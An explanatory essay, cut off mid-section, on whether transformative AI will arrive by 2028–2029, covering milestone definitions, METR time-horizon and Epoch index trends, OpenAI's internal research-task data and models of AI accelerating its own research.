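# Will transformative AI arrive within two to three years, and what follows if it does not?

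## What would have to happen, and by when

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers and company leaders expect machines to match top human experts at almost all mental work between 2027 and 2029, which could bring about such a change. Others think that will take decades. Governments and investors now plan around these forecasts, known as timelines, so forecasters could lose money and credibility if their dates pass without the predicted event.

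Much of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of November 2026 forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who quote timelines are often talking about different things. One person who says "AGI by 2028" means a program running in one company's data centre, while another means an economy in which companies have stopped hiring accountants.

### The milestones

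The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky gave a rough definition, which is the comparison with the two revolutions, and a more detailed one that a technology can meet in any of three ways:

- AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
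- AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly.

The rough definition is about what has happened to the world, while the jobs test is about what machines could do if put to work. Karnofsky conceded that neither strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the jobs test would quite likely meet the rough definition too.

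The change he had in mind is larger than readers tend to assume. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. His charts show that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. So a technology on the scale of the personal computer or the internet would fall well short of transformative.

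Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's founding charter has similar wording. How much work counts as "most", and which work to include, remains open. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental faculties. In 2025 they scored GPT-5 at 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a mostly looser term, because a system could transform the world through one or two sciences and be useless elsewhere. AGI could also exist in a laboratory for years without transforming anything.

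High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the version of transformative AI used in surveys of experts, has two meanings. In the older one, AI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the newer one, which Katja Grace and colleagues put to thousands of AI researchers, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two questions should get nearly the same answer, but the median answers were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. More likely, people give a later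 date when they picture a whole job than when they picture a task. A survey date is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

The newest milestones come from people who expect AI research to be the first profession automated. The AI Futures Project, best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines a series of them in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The lowest is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. A more advanced one is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research, making every human researcher obsolete. Its "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, matches that of the top human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, proposes that an AI qualifies as a SAR if a company would rather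 fire all its human researchers than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI.

The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is broader than a SAR, which only has to master one profession. TED-AI is a higher bar than the older HLMI because it is measured against the best expert instead of the typical worker, but it is also a lower bar because it leaves out the physical parts of jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The highest milestone is artificial superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional.

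The definition depends heavily on the word "virtually." A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's forecast compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. The complaint is fair, because AI could pass most of the list years before it passes the last few items, and two honest judges could then disagree about whether a TED-AI had arrived. The SAR test is easier to settle, at least for people inside the company, because it depends on whether the company still needs its researchers.

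### The singularity, from Good to Kurzweil

The SAR is a separate milestone because of a sixty-year-old idea called recursive self-improvement. If AI can do the research that produces better AI, the better AI can do that research better still. Most forecasters now use "singularity" to mean a period in which AI improves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows.

The argument for the loop first appeared in full in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than people can. The improved machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good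 thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but that does not refute the argument. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder, which Good did not establish.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its modern name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He credited the word "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann about accelerating technology, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential and saw four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. He argued that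 once such an intelligence drove progress, it would create still more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale, and people would have to discard every existing model of the future.

Vinge expected the event within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if the prediction failed, hardware would level off early in the twenty-first century, leaving very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up.

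Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did the arithmetic in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Behind it stands what he named the law of accelerating returns: each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology gets exponentially better and cheaper. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of that size, so each year's new hardware adds

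10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also about 10²⁶. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy that much computing capacity, and that a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. He placed the singularity at that point, in 2045. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, making it indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

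AI Impacts found two weaknesses in Kurzweil's forecast. Nothing in his calculation explains why the great disruption should wait until machines have a billion times humanity's capacity, when they match it more than a decade earlier. His claim that software will keep up with hardware also depends on fast progress in brain science, but he never compared the two timelines in years.

The three men disagree about the date, and also about how soon the world would change after human-level AI. Good and Vinge expected the explosion to follow soon after the first machine more intelligent than people, while Kurzweil left about sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. People still disagree about this, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2029 could expect the world to change soon afterwards or many years later.

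### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the path to transformative AI into three stages. The first is the existence of a capability in some system, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, operational deployment, people have built the capability into widely used products and ways of working. In the third, the onset of societal transformation, AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states.

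AGI, HLMI, SAR and TED-AI all belong to the first stage. Karnofsky's jobs test does too, although people usually quote it as a test of economic change. Only his rough definition, with its comparison to the industrial revolution, belongs entirely to the last stage.

The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So somebody can consistently believe that a laboratory will have a TED-AI by 2028 and that economists will not see its effects in the statistics until the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The two groups argue as if one of them had to be wrong, but computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly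 forecast transformation.

Electricity may be a poor guide, though. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own adoption by fitting itself into a company's systems. So the lag is possible and has precedent, but it wouldn't necessarily last forty years.

### How to read a date

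Counted from December 2026, "within two to three years" means by December 2028 on a strict reading and by December 2029 on a lenient one. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI falls between those deadlines, and Vinge's outer limit falls just after the later one.

A careful forecaster spreads her belief over many years instead of naming a single date, and she reports points on that distribution. The probability she gives for an event by a certain date is the share of the distribution that lies before that date. The median is the date at which that share reaches 50%, so she thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after.

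The spread is usually lopsided, because the event cannot happen in the past but may be very far off. Eli Lifland's timeline of December 2025, which came with the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will automate coding, is a good example, although he has since moved to much earlier dates. He put 10% before the middle of 2027, 50% before the middle of 2032 and 90% before 2085. The first half of his belief ran out in under seven years, and the next 40% needed more than fifty. In a distribution with such a long tail, the single most likely year comes well before the median, and newspapers mix the two up. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported that the group had delayed its prediction of 2027. For the group 2027 had been the most likely year, and its project leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that their timelines had been longer than that on the day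 they published. (They had since become a bit longer still, so the headline was not all wrong.)

A forecast whose median falls outside the window can still give a substantial chance of arrival within it. Earlier in 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double the previous estimate. That is a large enough chance to matter to a government deciding whether to prepare.

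Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, made this prediction testable. Such AI should be able to automate AI research, the remote part of scientific work at most companies or laboratories, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI plainly cannot do this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The essay took Anthropic's "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%.

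The sceptic gave a 94% chance that the date would pass without powerful AI, and Anthropic gave 50%. If that happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by 94 to 50, which is less than two to one. If powerful AI arrives by the date, the evidence favours Anthropic by 50 to 6, which is more than eight to one. One missed date at even odds should therefore shift opinion a little, while a string of them, or a single miss by someone who claimed 95%, should shift it a great deal.

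Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies did slow it and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met, but the public may still count it as a failure.

### Where the world stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed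 the proof the next day, and that the hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems AI had solved since September. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Yet only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026).

The proof and the business figure are compatible because the proof is evidence about capability and the figure is evidence about deployment. We cannot conclude from low adoption that no TED-AI exists, or from any theorem that an economy has changed.

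Transformative AI has not arrived by the rough definition, because nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened. AI also fails the jobs test, since it cannot yet do, unaided, the work behind most of the world's jobs or half its wages. It comes closer on science. One of Karnofsky's examples was AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science but remains limited in others, and mathematics in late 2026 looks a good deal like that. But he required the acceleration to lead to a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, and the theorems produced so far have not done that.

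HLMI and full automation of labour are further off because both include manual work. AGI in RAND's sense is not here either, though a generous reading of "most economically valuable work" brings it closer than it was a year ago. Current models fall short of TED-AI because their abilities are not broad enough. Claude has now outdone every human expert on a problem they had failed to solve for 167 years, but Understanding AI reasonably suggests that such models might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

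The Automated Coder is the milestone whose status is hardest to judge. An AI can write most of a laboratory's code without replacing its programmers, so the share of lines it writes is a bad measure of whether it could replace them. Redwood Research noted in late 2025 that Claude probably already wrote a majority of Anthropic's committed code, while employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, and a laboratory may be close to the milestone or past it without outsiders knowing. No laboratory has a SAR if the test is whether it could fire all its researchers, and even Lifland and colleagues, who expect one soon, place it in 2027.

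## Extrapolating from the tasks AI can already do

The most common argument for an early date extends a trend line. Its supporters usually present it as a chart, but it rests on four premises:

1. A single scale can measure how capable an AI system is.
2. Scores on that scale have grown exponentially.
3. They will keep growing at that rate for several more years.
4. A higher score means that AI can do correspondingly more real work.

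If all four premises are true, we can predict the year when AI will handle projects that take a skilled person months, which make up much of AI research. The evidence for fast growth is good. The premise about real work is the weakest, and outsiders could hardly test it until OpenAI began publishing data on its own researchers' tasks in September 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can complete. The model itself is usually several times faster.

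They wanted such a scale because models soon learn to ace each ordinary test, or benchmark, and scores on one can't be compared with scores on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has written a single test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for a model that writes complex programs. Human working time puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, which is true on average but not of every task.

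METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers start with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as possible, and average the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks they have to rely on estimates.) They then run the AI six times on each task. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains, they fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

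p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which works out at h / 4^(1/β).

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Those two values make β equal to 1, so the curve implies a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

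A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the mixed third.

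### The growth so far

From 2019 to early 2025 the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly an hour. METR (2026) repeated the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this speed comes from the choice of tasks, because the old tasks gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The times for the long tasks are also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

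Models had nearly outgrown even the larger collection by February 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR warns that any value above 16 hours measured with that collection is unreliable, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated the caution when Mythos Preview reached that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* reports its main results: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, growing tenfold a year.

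METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It could not exclude a curve that levels off later, since the early part of such a curve also looks exponential. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to areas outside software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon of one work week in software is therefore weak evidence of the horizon in, say, accounting.

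### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes a different route to a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges dozens of benchmarks, 37 of them by the count of Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

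score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. That is over four months' progress at the usual rate, and Astra had come out only in September. But the overall score can hide differences between domains. Jaeho Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, showed Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software, by 164 to 167. Epoch scored Astra at 166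 overall at the time, rather than 169. The software score is probably more relevant to forecasting automated AI research.

The two scales show fairly similar rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the models METR had tested.

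The ECI rises in roughly a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially, though both describe the same models. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure is an interval scale, one on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. He is right that the claim "AI is improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the measure used. But a forecast needs only a threshold that matters and a regular trend towards it, and hours of human work at least give the threshold a meaning.

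### From 16 hours to a work-year

If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, the time it takes to reach a target H is

D × log₂(H / h₀).

Mythos Preview's time horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. At 105 days per doubling, close to METR's latest rate, the horizon reaches a work-month in March 2027 and a work-year in March 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it reaches them in March 2028 and April 2030. The slower rate delays the work-month by one year and the work-year by two, which moves the work-year from before December 2028 to after December 2029.

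The starting point is uncertain too. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier model, is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. If the 16-hour estimate is proportionally as uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 88 hours.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a work-month | Reaches a work-year |
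|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 105 days | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 16 hours | 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 88 hours | 105 days | June 2026 | July 2027 |
| 7 hours | 7 months | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 88 hours | 7 months | September 2026 | October 2028 |

For a given doubling time, an error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same amount. An error in the doubling time shifts the date for work-year tasks more than the date for work-month tasks, because reaching a work-year takes more doublings.

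Later evidence makes the 88-hour rows unlikely, since they put the horizon at a work-month by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a week. Starting from 16 hours in March, the horizon would reach about 54 hours by mid-September at the fast rate and about 29 at the slow rate. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is between the two, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks. Either way, progress has been faster than METR first projected. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR calculated in March 2025 that the horizon would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031.

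An AI with a 50% chance of finishing a year-long software task is also not necessarily a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), let alone an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Nobody knows what horizon either would require. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability, or a horizon of ten work-years, gets a later date from the same chart.

### Whether the growth will last

The main reason to expect a slowdown is limited computing power. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* says that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies at first used little of their computing power for this, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total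 does. The essay therefore predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by then, but the predicted period has another year to run.

Epoch AI found a similar break when it looked for acceleration on four measures. On three of them, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as those that don't. The fourth, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A single change in method could have caused such a break, and companies might not find another such change.

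Other people expect growth to become faster than exponential. They reason, as Todd describes it, that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to keep going for several months, since the skills are the same. One of his readers objected that people don't work like that. Being able to build a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to lead a project of several years. I find this objection persuasive for judgement but less so for stamina, and nobody has yet measured which of the two limits AI on long tasks.

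AI could also speed up its own development. METR's study of Anthropic, on which Lifland and colleagues base much of their forecast, suggests that this has begun. If so, progress may be faster than even the 105-day line implies.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

METR has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do a professional's day of work. Its contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, while an employee already knows the code and the people. An expert in the field may therefore need much less time than METR's figure, according to Naam as little as a tenth of it. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR (2026) adds that companies can train their models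 on anything a program can grade, so such tests tend to overstate AI's abilities.

In a November 2026 essay, Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He set the OpenAI figure higher than the company's data alone would give, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives estimates of six to nine hours, which are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

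OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to those two points, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The close agreement with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, but the size of the gap looks real. Google's figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. It covers only one period, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing.

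Several things make the gap look larger than it is:

- Different clocks account for part of it. If METR's contractors take ten times as long as an insider, only a factor of three or four remains. An employer deciding whether to replace an insider would still care about the whole gap.
- The conversion from index scores to horizons overshoots even on METR's own tasks. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos Preview, against the 4 hours that Naam reports.
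- OpenAI did not time people on these tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the first report in the series, explains that an AI classifier judges success and that the task lengths are estimates. Errors of both kinds flatten the curve, which pulls the 80% horizon down much further than the 50% horizon.

Other features of the data may make AI look more capable than it is. In that first report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Researchers may have learned to avoid the tasks AI fails at, which would raise success without any improvement in AI, or they may be handing over more ambitious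 tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

A single horizon for "AI research" averages over kinds of task at which AI's success varies widely. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A SAR would have to do all of these well, so its arrival depends more on the tasks AI does worst than on its average performance.

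### Reliability and judgement

For many jobs, even the 80% horizon overstates what AI can do, because an employee who failed at one short task in five would soon lose the job. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) by writing 544 questions that people find easy, building on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

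Small error rates add up over a long task. If a job has 23 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and one mistake ruins it, the AI will finish it about half the time. Agents do better than this calculation suggests when they can notice and fix their mistakes. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that trip models up. Mathematics is the most favourable case because a proof checker rejects every faulty step. This helps explain how Alpöge and Claude could produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis while AI's horizon on ordinary research tasks was a couple of hours.

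Most office work has no such checker. Faisal reports that in METR's November update, no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports a similar result for six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### How far the gap would move the dates

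A constant gap delays arrival by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 17 months at 105 days each, or about three years at seven months each. If the factor also holds at 50% success, the fast line in the table would reach a real work-year in August 2029 instead of March 2028, which is after the strict deadline of December 2028 but before the lenient one a year later. The slow line would move from April 2030 to March 2033. These delays are large compared with a window of two to three years.

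Some evidence suggests that the gap is constant. METR's first paper found that AI succeeds less often on untidy tasks, but according to a review at emptysqua.re, progress was similar on untidy and tidy ones. Naam thinks the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

OpenAI's published figures partly support him. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. The same two-point calculation puts the 50% horizon in March at about 50 minutes, which means it doubled about every five months between then and October. That is slower than METR's latest rate but faster than its earlier one. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace it would take nearly fifteen years to reach a work-month.

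The fifteen-year estimate is too sensitive to small changes in the data to serve as a forecast. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and the estimate would fall to five and a half years. Seven months of estimates from one company show that AI is much less reliable at real research than at METR's tasks, but are too few to establish how quickly that is changing.

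## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Forecasts that extrapolate from a trend assume that AI companies will keep improving their models at the recent rate. Many people who expect transformative AI early think recursive self-improvement will raise that rate, because AI is already taking over part of the research. Most people in the field now accept that AI helps, but they disagree about how much and about whether the effect compounds or fades.

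AI can start to speed up its own development long before it can do a researcher's whole job. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains a model of this process that Tom Davidson published in 2023. A coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building a new AI speeds up the next one very slightly. One that does half the work speeds it up a lot, and if it does all the work, development no longer has to wait for people. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

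### The growth equation

AI research has two main inputs. Labour, whether human or artificial, comes up with ideas and writes the code to test them, and computing power runs the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines the two with a formula he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, times computing power to the power 0.45. If we add a term for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, we get

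g = k × Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ × S⁻ᵝ

where S is the efficiency of the software (how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing), g is the growth rate of S, L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, k is a constant and a is 0.55. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, research labour L rises only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does it, L rises with software efficiency S, because doubling S lets the same chips run twice as much AI labour. If we replace L with S and hold C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵝ. Each improvement then takes less time than the last if a is greater than β, and more time if a is smaller.

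Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.3, the second takes 5.0 months and the third 4.2, and at that pace infinitely many doublings would fit into about 38 months, though physical limits would stop the process well before then. If β is 0.8, the second doubling takes 7.1 months and the third 8.5, and the growth rate slowly falls toward zero. I. J. Good assumed the first case in his 1965 argument. Nobody has measured β well enough to rule out either case.

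Companies also buy more chips every year, and a rising C can keep progress fast even when a is smaller than β. But progress would then depend on money, factories and electricity, which AI can't copy the way it copies software.

### When half the work stays slow

The most common objection to runaway progress is that AI speeds up only some of the work. Take a research project that lasts ten weeks. For five of them the researcher thinks and writes code, and for the other five she waits for experiments to run. If AI makes her part 12 times as fast, it shrinks to about three days, but the experiments still take five weeks. The project is finished in 5.4 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.85. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. In general,

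speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Tripling the pace is impossible unless AI accelerates more than two-thirds of the work.

Overlapping the projects doesn't remove the limit if the company's chips are already busy. Reassigning people doesn't remove it either. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a note in July 2026 on what a large rise in code output implies for research, and one of his readers worked through a similar case. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, reducing coding time to zero lets her spend all her time on the other half, which at most doubles her output.

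A strict bottleneck is an extreme assumption, though, because researchers who are short of computing power can substitute labour for it. They can run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early, and think longer about which to run. Greenblatt's formula allows for such substitution and has no ceiling, but its returns diminish steeply. In the formula, 12 times the labour gives 3.9 times the software progress, and every doubling of progress requires about 3.5 times the labour. Kwa's guess in the note, which METR (2026) published as his personal opinion, matches that last figure. He guessed that overall research would reach double speed at about 3.5-fold researcher uplift.

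The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for a strict bottleneck and one for Greenblatt's formula, and the higher it is, the less a shortage of chips matters. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour and computing power were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but they were complements in another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. If they are complements, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. Four companies' past spending can't settle the question, especially since none of them had anything like the amount of AI labour being considered here. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he writes that nobody knows how progress behaves when there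 is far more talent than computing power. He thinks it could fizzle out or "go vertical".

### From automated coding to runaway progress

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, estimates when the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development would begin. The model has three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power for training multiplied by software efficiency. The time horizon grows with effective compute until it reaches the length the model's designers require of an Automated Coder. Faster coding lets the company prepare more experiments, but computing power increasingly limits how many it can run.

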